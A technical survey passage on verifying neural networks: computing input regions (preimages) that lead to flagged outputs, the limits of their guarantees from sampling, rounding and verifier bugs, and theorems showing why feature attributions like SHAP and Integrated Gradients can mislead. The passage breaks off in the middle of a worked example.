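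In control, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines backward and forward computation. It finds the lowest and highest values each state variable can take before the system enters a target set, which gives a box around the preimage. It then searches the box for the largest region whose over-approximated next states all lie within the target. This region is a sound under-approximation of the preimage. When the system's motion is not fully determined, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) computes outer approximations of the states that may reach the target and inner approximations of the states that must.

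Some researchers also accept less certainty to gain speed. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* computes polytopes whose guarantee holds with a chosen probability, and *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* uses an approximate enumeration of unsafe regions in training a network.

Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, take a different route and change the model so that inverting it is easy. Their predictor, TRIO, outputs a single number:

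$$F(x) = \min_{r} \left[\, \beta_r + \phi_r(d_r(x)) \,\right]$$

Each component $r$ has a centre, and $d_r(x)$ is the distance from that centre to the input, stretched by learned amounts in different directions. The function $\phi_r$ is strictly increasing and can itself be a neural network. Suppose an output is flagged when it is at most $t$. Since the output is the minimum of the components' values, it is flagged exactly when at least one of those values is at most $t$. Because $\phi_r$ is increasing, component $r$ meets this condition exactly when $d_r(x)$ is within a certain limit. The preimage is therefore a union of ellipsoids, at most one per component, and only their sizes need to be computed.

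Hess and Feuerriegel compared TRIO with running PREMAP2 on an ordinary network, using a test function of two variables whose low values lie in several separate basins. PREMAP2 reached 80% coverage after about two minutes, and its coverage was no higher after four. TRIO's preimage took 0.01 seconds to compute and was exact for TRIO. Its overlap with the true function's preimage was 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.80 for PREMAP2's region.

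TRIO's preimages are exact for TRIO, but an investigator needs the preimages of the network that failed. If one trained TRIO to imitate that network, the ellipsoids would describe the imitation. Hess and Feuerriegel prove that a large enough TRIO model can approximate any continuous function, and its preimages, as closely as desired. However, the error they can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to $Q^{-1/d}$, where $Q$ is the number of components and $d$ the number of inputs. Halving this guaranteed error takes four times as many components with two inputs, and about 134 million times as many with the 27 inputs of the smallest traffic-sign patch.

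## What does a computed region guarantee, and when does the guarantee fail?

A preimage algorithm usually returns an approximate region, unless the network was designed to be easy to invert. To rely on that region, a user has to know whether it includes inputs outside the true preimage or omits inputs inside it, and which of the reported numbers are proven. The proof also depends on assumptions about the computer, the specification and the inputs.

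### Missed failures and false alarms

In the two-sensor network, the under-approximation is the inner square, where both readings are at least 0.75, and it leaves out the flagged input (0.9, 0.65). The over-approximation is the outer square, where both readings are at least 0.5. It includes (0.6, 0.6), whose output is a harmless 0.2.

An operator who wants to avoid failures needs the outer square. Staying outside it avoids every failure, but also some harmless states. For the largest controller in the PREMAP experiments, whose over-approximation had 1.24 times the preimage's volume, about a fifth of the avoided states would be harmless. An auditor who has to demonstrate a fault needs the inner square, because every input in it reproduces the failure. An auditor who has to sign off on the system needs the outer square, because an under-approximation can miss failures.

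The same asymmetry applies to claims about how common an output is. Zhang and colleagues use under-approximations to prove that at least a given share of inputs leads to a given output. An over-approximation can't prove this, because it may include inputs that lead to other outputs, but it can prove that the share is at most a given figure. For the two-sensor network, the squares show that between 6.25% and 25% of possible readings are flagged, and the true figure is 12.5%.

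These roles swap when the computed region describes harmless inputs, as in most of the image results for PREMAP and PREMAP2. Those under-approximations are therefore more useful to an operator than to an auditor looking for faults.

### What PREMAP proves and what it estimates

The linear bounds prove that each of PREMAP's polytopes is valid, but a reported coverage of 75% or 90% is only an estimate. The volume of the preimage is unknown, and finding the exact total volume of the polytopes takes a lot of computation in many dimensions. PREMAP therefore estimates both volumes by counting random points, and it stops when the estimated coverage reaches the target.

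The difference between exact and estimated volumes matters when a result is close to the threshold. The soundness proof for Zhang and colleagues' algorithm for proving that an output is common assumes exact volumes, but the pseudocode compares an estimated volume with the threshold. For two controllers, one balancing a pole and one landing a spacecraft, the threshold was 90% and the reported result was 90.0%. If that figure came from 10,000 random points, its standard error would be 0.3 percentage points, and the true share could easily be just under 90%. The algorithm could instead add up the polytopes' exact volumes at the end, since they don't overlap, or keep refining until the estimate exceeds the threshold by a safe margin.

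Sampling also can't distinguish a full region from a nearly full one. In one test, each pixel of a handwritten digit could vary by up to 0.04. The verifier α,β-CROWN stopped after 267 seconds without determining whether the network always classified the digit correctly. PREMAP took three seconds to find two polytopes that covered 100% of the variants, "up to sampling error", as Zhang and colleagues put it. If the polytopes fill the region, the network is robust there. But an uncovered sliver too thin for the samples to hit could still contain a misclassified image, so PREMAP's result doesn't prove robustness either.

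Rare failures are the hardest case. If one input in a million is flagged, 10,000 random points will contain no flagged input about 99% of the time, and PREMAP then has little information for choosing its cuts. PREMAP2, by Björklund and colleagues, can skip branches without samples. This only shrinks an under-approximation, but it would make an over-approximation unsound, because the skipped branches might contain flagged inputs. INVPROP computes its bounds without sampling, so it is a better choice when flagged outputs are rare.

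### Why exact answers are expensive

Marzari and colleagues proved in 2023 that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-hard. A construction in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) suggests where such hardness comes from. It turns a logical formula with $m$ clauses into a ReLU network of about the same size. When every input is 0 (false) or 1 (true), the network outputs the number of clauses that this assignment satisfies. Any other input gives an output no higher than the one obtained by rounding its values to 0 or 1.

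Suppose we flag any output of $m$. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the preimage is empty. Otherwise, the flagged corners of the input cube are exactly the satisfying assignments, so counting them is as hard as counting the formula's solutions.

An investigator might settle for knowing whether the failures are confined to one small part of the input space. Wurm measures this by the preimage's diameter, the greatest distance between two flagged inputs, and proves that deciding whether it is below a given limit is co-NP-complete. Two flagged inputs that lie far enough apart prove that the diameter is too large, but there is probably no short proof in general that it is small enough.

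Suppose we add to any network an input between 0 and 1 that the network ignores. If a flagged input exists, it stays flagged whether the ignored value is 0 or 1, so the preimage's diameter is at least 1. If none exists, the preimage is empty and counts as small. A fast test for small diameter would therefore quickly determine whether the network can fail at all, which is already known to be hard.

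Wurm points out that the hardness proof relies entirely on the possibility that the preimage is empty, and leaves open the case where it is known to be nonempty. Investigations usually involve the nonempty case, because the investigator already has a flagged input. Wurm also notes that this problem is in the same complexity class as robustness verification, so existing verifiers can be applied to it by running two copies of the network side by side.

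These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be much easier. But the difficulty extends beyond a few contrived sets of weights. Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that, under standard assumptions, adding random noise to every weight does not make exact verification fast on average.

### Accepting a small error

One way to lower the cost is to give up a little certainty. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* does this with a method called RF-ProVe, which allows a small share of the region to lie outside the preimage. It is based on random forests, which are collections of decision trees trained on different random subsets of the data:

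1. Draw 20,000 random inputs from the domain, run the network on each and record whether the output is flagged.
2. Train many shallow decision trees on these examples. Each tree cuts the domain along one feature at a time, so its leaves are boxes.
3. Select the boxes that contain only flagged examples.
4. Draw $n$ new points in each selected box, and keep the box only if all of them are flagged.

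The last step provides the guarantee. Suppose that only a fraction $p$ of a box is flagged, and that $p$ is below the required purity $R$. The chance that $n$ independent points are all flagged is $p^n$, which is less than $R^n$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough that

$$R^n \le \delta, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}.$$

The experiments used $\delta = 0.001$ and $R = 0.995$. Their natural logarithms are about −6.908 and −0.00501, so each box needs 1,379 points. A box that is more than 0.5% harmless then has less than one chance in a thousand of passing. The formula doesn't depend on the number of input features or the size of the network.

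The guarantee for the whole region is weaker than the guarantee for one box, because a large forest has many boxes that could each pass by luck. Forests in the paper have up to 32,000 candidate boxes. If all of them were slightly too impure, up to 32 would be expected to pass. Dividing $\delta$ by 32,000 fixes this and raises the requirement to only about 3,450 points per box.

Overlap between boxes can also push the harmless share of their union above 0.5%, if the boxes share most of their flagged volume but each has its own harmless corner. In addition, the algorithm accepts a box without drawing new points if it already contains enough of the original examples. Those examples are not an independent test of the box, because the tree placed its edges to exclude harmless examples. Drawing new points every time would remove this weakness.

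The measured errors were nevertheless small. The table compares four methods on two tasks. VCAS is a set of nine small networks that advise pilots whether to climb or descend to avoid a collision, and its figures are averages over all nine. Dubinsrejoin is a controller with eight inputs and two layers of 256 units that steers an aircraft into formation with another. ε-ProVe is an earlier probabilistic method that uses a single decision tree. The target coverage was 90%, and "error" is the share of the returned region that lies outside the preimage.

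| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0 | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0 | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0 | 656 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

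On Dubinsrejoin, RF-ProVe was the only method to reach the target, and it used far fewer pieces. ε-ProVe ran into memory problems. PREMAP produced 1,002 polytopes, so it seems to have stopped at a limit of 1,000 cuts, which Zhang and colleagues also used. RF-ProVe needed to test its boxes on new points. Without that step, it returned 308 boxes with an error of 3.4%.

The advantage on VCAS is less clear. Björklund and colleagues report that PREMAP2 covered 93.1% of the VCAS preimage in 0.16 seconds with 17 polytopes, all proved. They used a different computer, so the times aren't directly comparable, but accepting an error doesn't seem necessary for speed on networks this small. On Dubinsrejoin, however, PREMAP2 covered only 20.7% in ten minutes when it cut along ReLU boundaries, although cutting along input features suits this task better.

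An error of 0.3% may be acceptable for seeing roughly where a controller fails. It is much less acceptable when the region is supposed to be safe and an attacker is trying to break the system, because they will search for inputs in that 0.3% rather than choose inputs at random.

### The coverage theorem

The paper also proves a theorem about coverage, but its assumptions are much stronger than those behind the test on each box. It assumes that the preimage consists exactly of separate boxes whose edges are parallel to the axes. If $\xi$ is the width of the smallest cell that the trees can resolve, every side of every box must be at least $k\xi$ for some $k \ge 3$. With $N$ inputs, the theorem then guarantees a coverage of at least

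$$\left(\frac{k-2}{k}\right)^N.$$

ReLU networks generally have preimages with slanted faces. Even the triangle in the two-sensor example is not a finite union of such boxes.

The guarantee also becomes very weak as the number of inputs grows. With $k = 3$, the guaranteed coverage is 3.7% for three inputs and 0.015% for eight. Larger boxes increase it, but the experiments used trees of depth 5, for which $\xi$ is $1/32$ of the domain's width, so $k$ can be at most 32. The guaranteed coverage is therefore at most 60% for eight inputs, and at most about $10^{-22}$ for the 784 pixels of a small image of a digit.

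The theorem also requires each of the smallest cells to contain about $n$ training points, which takes more than $n/\xi^N$ points in total. That is about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ points for eight inputs and about 45 million for the three inputs that vary in VCAS, but the experiments used 20,000. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the 90% coverage in the table, which, like PREMAP's, was estimated from random points. The purity test is the part of RF-ProVe's theory that applies to the networks in the experiments.

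### When the computer doesn't match the proof

Most proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round them. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit the difference. They searched efficiently for inputs that violated a complete verifier's robustness claims, and they constructed a network that made an incomplete verifier return a wrong result. They concluded that verifiers must model rounding accurately or conservatively, both in the network's calculations and in their own.

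Verifiers that bound their rounding errors carefully can still be wrong about a deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network computed in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs. Their simplest example is the sum $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$. A computer working in 32-bit precision returns 0, because it can't store $2^{24} + 1$ and rounds it to $2^{24}$. In 64-bit precision the answer is 1. The order of the additions, which depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, can also change the result.

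Szász and colleagues built such sums into a digit classifier as hidden switches. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit precision and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another classified 0.11% correctly when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten, using the same library and graphics processor. They tested ten verifier configurations on four of these networks. Every configuration missed the switch in the precision-dependent network and in at least one other. Three of the configurations used β-CROWN, the verifier on which PREMAP is built.

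These networks were sabotaged, and an honestly trained network is unlikely to contain anything similar. For an honestly trained network, the main concern is inputs near the edge of the region, and requiring a margin slightly above zero allows for them. Running the deployed system on a few test inputs would also reveal sabotage this crude.

To get a real guarantee, Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the environment so that the order of operations, the precision and the rounding never change. Bound propagation that follows the same steps is then sound for the deployed network. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. However, Wurm cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verifying networks in finite-precision arithmetic can be PSPACE-complete, which most researchers believe is harder than verifying them over the real numbers.

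### Bugs in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs, and mistakes in them are hard to notice. If one verifier reports a proof and nobody can find a counterexample, the proof may be correct, or a counterexample may exist that nobody has found. For example, at the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proving every instance in one set of image classifiers. The organisers later found that the result was unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

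*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests for such errors with networks trained to have known but hidden counterexamples. The training makes each network misclassify a few chosen inputs by a small margin, while making it robust to the attacks that verifiers normally use to look for counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues then discarded any of these inputs that a stronger attack could find. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

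The annual competition has since adopted a version of the benchmark. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the α,β-CROWN team proposed it, and every instance has a counterexample, so any reported proof probably reveals a bug.

Some verifiers produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, which greatly reduces the amount of code one has to trust. Zhou and colleagues point out that this works only for verifiers designed to produce such proofs. A check that needs less computation, and works for any under-approximation, is to run the network on random points inside it. If 1,379 points in a row are flagged, one can be confident that at least 99.5% of the region is flagged, by the same calculation that RF-ProVe uses. This would catch a serious bug but would probably miss a counterexample as well hidden as those in SoundnessBench.

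### When the specification is wrong

A proof can't correct a mistake in the specification. The algorithm will return a valid region even if the specification flags the wrong outputs or the domain contains inputs that never occur.

The PREMAP experiments contain a likely example of the first problem. In some of them, a square patch in the middle of a handwritten digit could take any pixel values, and the goal was to enclose the images that the network still gave the original label. The largest central patch was 11×11 pixels in a 28×28 image, which is enough room to draw a crossing in the middle of a 0 and turn it into a passable 8. Labeling that image 8 is arguably right, but the specification counts it as wrong.

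Most of the states in the lunar-lander experiment's domain could not occur in a real landing. Two of the controller's eight inputs indicate whether each leg is touching the ground. In the simulator each is either 0 or 1, where 1 means contact, but the experiment restricts both to values between 0.9 and 1. Yet the domain also includes heights well above the landing pad and a range of downward speeds. These unrealistic states don't affect the comparison of algorithms, which was the purpose of the experiment, but they would make the resulting region a poor explanation of how the controller behaves.

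Computing the region can help reveal such mistakes. An engineer can notice impossible states more easily from a list of the states that lead to "fire the main engine" than from a verdict that a property holds. Someone who knows the application still has to look at the list.

### Volume is not probability

Coverage weights every part of the domain equally, but inputs are seldom spread evenly. One eighth of the two-sensor domain is flagged, but the failure rate for this same preimage depends on which inputs occur. If the two sensors always agree and their shared reading is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the network fails a quarter of the time. If the readings always add up to 1, it never fails.

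The mismatch is much greater for images. When Zhang and colleagues increased the permitted change per pixel from 0.06 to 0.07, the volume of the domain grew by a factor of about $10^{52}$, so nearly all of the larger domain lies outside the smaller one. A region could cover 75% of the larger domain and still leave out every image within 0.06 of the original, and those may be the images that matter most.

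If a region is a proven under-approximation, every input in it is flagged, whatever the distribution of inputs. One can therefore collect real inputs, count how many fall inside the region, and use the result to estimate a lower bound on the actual failure rate. However, the search for the region would still have prioritized volume. Björklund and colleagues list non-uniform inputs as future work, which would let the algorithm concentrate on dangerous conditions.

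This reply doesn't work for RF-ProVe, because its guarantee is itself about volume. Flagged inputs can fill 99.5% of a box's volume while most of the real inputs in the box fall in the other 0.5%. A guarantee about real inputs would require drawing the test points from the distribution of real inputs.

### Regions that people cannot interpret

Some preimages consist largely of inputs that mean nothing to a person. *Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods of searching for images that digit classifiers assign to a chosen digit. The first starts from a random image and adjusts it with a standard equation solver until the network gives the desired output. The second works backwards through the layers and adds a random change at each one that does not affect that layer's output, which is possible whenever a layer has more inputs than outputs.

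They tried networks with one, two and six layers, and two vision transformers (a more modern design), one of which was 99.8% accurate. In every case they found images that the network assigned to the chosen digit with a probability of at least 0.9. The images looked a little like digits when the network had one layer, but like random noise when it had more.

The preimage of "3" over all possible images would include noise as well as threes. Pictures of digits are such a small part of the space of images that a region with high coverage might well contain none. Pattichis and colleagues did not measure how much of the preimage is noise, and neither of their methods, as described, keeps pixel values within the normal range, so some of their images may lie outside any sensible domain.

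A preimage full of noise is still faithful because the network does respond to noise this way, which matters to anyone worried about attacks. For other purposes, the usual remedy is to restrict the domain, for example to small changes to one photograph. The RF-ProVe paper avoids images, on the grounds that regions of pixel space have little meaning for safety analysis. In a control problem, each input is a physical quantity such as height or speed, so people can at least understand what a region refers to.

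A region can also have too many pieces for anyone to read. Each of PREMAP's 1,002 polytopes for Dubinsrejoin has up to six slanted faces, one for every inequality in the specification, and each face is defined by a weighted sum of eight inputs. RF-ProVe's 136 boxes are easier to read because each is a list of eight ranges, but that is still more than a thousand ranges. Over-approximations are sometimes much simpler. For one of the VCAS advisories, PREMAP enclosed the preimage in a single polytope on average, with only 4% more volume than the preimage. Having many pieces is also less of a problem when a program uses the region. A monitor can check whether the current state lies in any of the 1,002 polytopes by evaluating their inequalities.

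## What can be inferred from a feature attribution?

A feature attribution gives one number per feature, whereas describing a region of failures can take thousands of numbers. Attributions can also be computed for networks far too large for any preimage algorithm. People usually read the scores as predictions that lowering a feature with a large positive score should lower the output, and that changing a feature with a score of zero should make no difference. Such predictions would be very useful to an operator facing a flagged output, but whether the scores support them depends on the method, the network and the size of the change.

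### Four ways to score features

Let $f(x)$ be the output to explain and $p$ the number of features. The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when feature $j$ changes and the others stay fixed:

$$\phi_j = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x)$$

LIME draws random inputs $x'$ near $x$, runs the network on them and fits a linear function to the results. The scores are the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

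$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\left(\beta_0 + \beta^\top x' - f(x')\right)^2\right] + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2,$$

where the last term discourages large coefficients.

Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline $b$, such as an all-black image. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$\phi_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

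SHAP divides credit among features with the Shapley value from game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in a set $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the others take values from a baseline distribution. The score is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p - |S| - 1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$ in a random order. SHAP switches features from the baseline to their real values one at a time, in random order, and a feature's score is the average change in output when that feature is switched.

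For the two-sensor network at the input (0.9, 0.9), the output is 0.8 and the gradient is 1 for each reading. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the line from (0, 0) to the input. The gradient is 0 on the first five ninths of this line, where the readings add up to less than 1, and 1 on the rest, so each reading scores $0.9 \times \tfrac{4}{9} = 0.4$. SHAP also gives each reading 0.4, because it averages over both orders of adding the readings, and the full 0.8 always comes from the one added second.

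Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, single out two properties that Integrated Gradients and the usual version of SHAP share:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline, $\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then feature $j$ gets the score that the method would give it for $f_j$ alone.

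These properties, or axioms, sound like minimum standards for dividing credit. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that the Shapley value is the only way to divide credit that satisfies completeness and three similar axioms, and much of SHAP's appeal comes from this uniqueness.

### The case for attributions

Attributions take very little compute. A gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and Integrated Gradients takes a few dozen. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) used 100 steps of Integrated Gradients on colour images of 150,528 numbers each. By comparison, the traffic-sign experiments with PREMAP2 let at most 108 numbers vary and often ran out of time. Exact SHAP scores need $2^p$ values of $v$, which is impractical beyond about 20 features. However, sampling random orders gives an unbiased estimate, and a fast exact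 algorithm exists for decision trees.

The scores are also exact for some models, such as linear ones. If $f(x) = w^\top x + c$, the gradient for feature $j$ is $w_j$, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give $w_j$ times the feature's value minus its baseline average, $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$. A user can calculate the effect of any change to the input from any of these scores. Real networks aren't linear, but some are close to linear over the range that matters.

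For small enough changes, the gradient is reliable for any differentiable model. Bilodeau and colleagues use it to construct a test that perfectly separates models that respond to a tiny change in a feature from models that barely respond. They claim that a single neighbourhood size works for every differentiable model, which is too strong because a model can be flat at $x$ and rise steeply right beside it. In their proof, the size depends on the model. So a gradient of zero means that a sufficiently small change makes almost no difference, but the gradient doesn't indicate how small the change must be.

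In the two-sensor network, the gradient happens to hold over a wide range. Lowering one reading by 0.3 lowers the output by exactly 0.3, to 0.5, which is just enough to clear the flag. The gradient's prediction holds until the reading has fallen by 0.8, after which the output stays at zero.

### Choices behind the scores

Different methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5. Their survey traces such disagreements to five choices, which users seldom see and papers often leave unstated:

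- the reference: what input is the comparison with?
- the value function: what does it mean for a feature to be absent?
- the path: what route leads from the reference to the input?
- the perturbation distribution: which altered inputs count as nearby?
- the conservation rule: what quantity does the method pass back through the layers, and how does it divide it up?

Changing only the baseline can reverse the ranking of features. Suppose we explain the output at (0.9, 0.9) against a baseline of (0.9, 0) instead of (0, 0). Only the second reading differs between this baseline and the input, so Integrated Gradients assigns it the full 0.8 and assigns the first reading zero. The network is the same, and both attributions correctly describe how its output differs from the output at their baselines. But someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the first reading had nothing to do with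 the failure.

An all-black baseline causes a version of this problem in images. The formula multiplies each gradient by $x_j - b_j$, which is zero for a black pixel. Black pixels therefore get zero attribution even when they make up the object the network recognised, such as the black ski mask in one of Kavak and Wachinger's examples.

The value function matters when features are correlated. Suppose two sensors always agree, their shared reading is uniform between 0 and 1, and a network computes $f(x) = x_1$, ignoring the second sensor. At (0.9, 0.9) the output is 0.4 above its average. The usual version of SHAP draws absent features from the baseline regardless of the features that are present, and it attributes 0.4 to the first sensor and zero to the second. But to compute these values, it runs the network on inputs where the sensors disagree, which never occur in practice.

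The alternative is to average only over inputs consistent with the features that are present. Knowing that the second reading is 0.9 implies that the first is also 0.9, so each gets a score of 0.2, and a sensor that the network ignores gets half the credit. This can be a sensible answer to someone asking which readings are informative about the output, but not to an engineer asking which sensor the network uses. This method also violates linearity as defined above, so it falls outside the theorem in the next part, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove for complete and linear methods.

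The rules for passing signals back through the layers can be even less reliable. Guided Backpropagation modifies the gradient by discarding negative signals at each ReLU. Kavak and Wachinger found that its maps for an image's correct class and for a random wrong class had a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical. Yet the highest-scoring pixel in its maps fell on the object in 84% of images. Such a map looks convincing because it outlines the object, but it would look nearly the same whichever class the network had chosen.

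### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues, in a paper later published in *PNAS*, asked whether a user could predict a network's behaviour near an input from the attribution alone. They framed this as a hypothesis test. For example, a hospital might want to know whether a network responds to a watermark on its X-rays. The null hypothesis is that the output stays the same when the watermark's pixels vary within a distance $\delta$ of their current values, and the alternative is that the output changes in a particular way.

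The user sees the attribution $\phi(f)$ and applies some rule $h$, which returns the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure how well the rule works. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it. Each is taken over the worst model in the relevant set, where $\mathcal{F}_0$ contains the models that satisfy the null hypothesis and $\mathcal{F}_1$ those that satisfy the alternative:

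$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big[1 - h(\phi(f))\big] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(f))$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects with probability $\tau$ has a specificity of $1 - \tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can do better:

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) + \mathrm{Sens}(h) \le 1$$

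It rests on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline sometimes takes values outside the neighbourhood being considered. A black image usually meets the condition on the baseline, as does a training set with at least one example far enough away. Second, the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way near $x$ and are made of a few linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions exactly.

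The proof constructs models that depend on one feature only. By linearity, the score of that feature is the same as if the others didn't exist, and completeness then determines it:

$$\phi_j = f(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f(X_j)]$$

The model's behaviour near $x$ affects this formula only through $f(x_j)$ and the part of the baseline that lies near $x$. Farther away, the model can be linear with any slope, and some slope gives the baseline average the value needed to produce the desired score.

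For example, suppose the feature's current value is 0.5, its baseline is 0, and the neighbourhood of interest is the range from 0.4 to 0.6. The score is then $f(0.5) - f(0)$. All three models in the table are linear from 0 to 0.4.

| Model | Output between 0.4 and 0.6 | $f(0.5)$ | $f(0)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | constant at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | rises from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | constant at 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

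Models A and B both have a score of zero, but small changes to the feature don't affect A's output and strongly affect B's. Any rule based on the score must reject with the same probability, $h(0)$, for both models. Its specificity is therefore at most $1 - h(0)$ because of A, and its sensitivity is at most $h(0)$ because of B. Model C is identical to A near the input but has a score of 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, where someone wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better outcome, such as approval for a loan. Any score is consistent with both a model where raising the feature helps and one where it hurts. The other use is detecting spurious features such as the watermark. A score of zero doesn't imply that the network ignores the feature. They mention a study of clinical trials that used Shapley values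 near zero to identify eligibility criteria with no effect on patients' survival. The theorem implies this inference isn't valid in general.

### What a worst-case theorem leaves open

Specificity and sensitivity are both defined by the worst-case model, so a single pair like A and B is enough to prove the theorem. The theorem does not establish how often trained networks behave this way. Knowing more about the network, for instance that it is almost linear, rules out most of the models used in the proof.

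The assumption about the baseline also suggests a way to avoid the failure in the theorem. If the baseline $b$ differs from $x$ in only one feature, Integrated Gradients and SHAP give that feature a score of exactly $f(x) - f(b)$, which is the effect of changing it. The failure therefore comes from using a distant baseline when the user wants to compare the input with something nearby. However, a user who picks a baseline this close could get the same number by running the network on it.

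Bilodeau and colleagues also examine less extreme cases, including the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution. For certain baselines that average zero, any complete and linear score at $x = 1$ has a different sign from the gradient in more than a quarter of these models.

They also ran experiments on eight datasets. Five were tables of data on wines, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and abalone, and three were collections of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). They trained ten networks on each dataset, and average accuracy on the seven classification tasks ranged from 80% to 100%. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on 20 such variants. This gave them the true answers to two questions:

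- For recourse, is the output higher on average when the feature goes up or when it goes down?
- For spurious features, does the output vary more than it does in 80% of comparable cases?

They then tried to answer both questions from the attribution scores, using 40 thresholds, and plotted correct detections against false alarms. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Integrated Gradients generally worked better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with one that set every feature to zero. LIME, the gradient and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but all the methods were close to random on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tables were simple enough for the gradient to stay accurate over a wider range.

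These results show that the problem isn't confined to contrived models. However, the image experiments tested individual pixels, ten per image. People rarely read a heat map one pixel at a time, and changing a whole region might have given different results. The networks were also small by current standards.

### Querying the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the network on enough altered inputs to find out. To test for a spurious feature, one can draw random values of the feature within the neighbourhood and check whether the output ever changes. If we know a limit on how fast the output can change, a large response can't be confined to a tiny part of the neighbourhood, so random points will probably hit it. RF-ProVe's test of a box relies on the same reasoning.

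They give the example of a watermark that covers ten pixels and a network whose output can change at most as fast as its input. By their calculation, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the pixels, with a sensitivity above 90% and no false alarms. For a single pixel, about a dozen would be enough. The number needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this approach doesn't work for questions about whole images. It also requires a known limit on the network's rate of change, and the provable limits for large networks are often very loose.

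Many useful questions about a flagged output involve only a few features. An engineer who wants to know whether recalibrating one sensor would clear the flag can run the network on a hundred values of that reading in well under a second. The result is more reliable than any attribution because it comes from the network's actual behaviour over the relevant range.

### Relevant features with a score of zero

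Another line of criticism compares Shapley values with a logical standard. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) starts from abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that guarantee the prediction when held at their present values, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of exactly zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. The proof concerns exact Shapley values, so better sampling wouldn't remove the discrepancy.

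Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two features that can each be 0 or 1. When $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1 regardless of $x_2$. When $x_1 = 0$, the output is 1.5 if $x_2 = 1$ and −0.5 if $x_2 = 0$. We want to explain the output at (1, 1). Holding $x_1$ at 1 guarantees it, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. With all four inputs equally likely, the average outputs are:

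- 0.75 with neither feature fixed;
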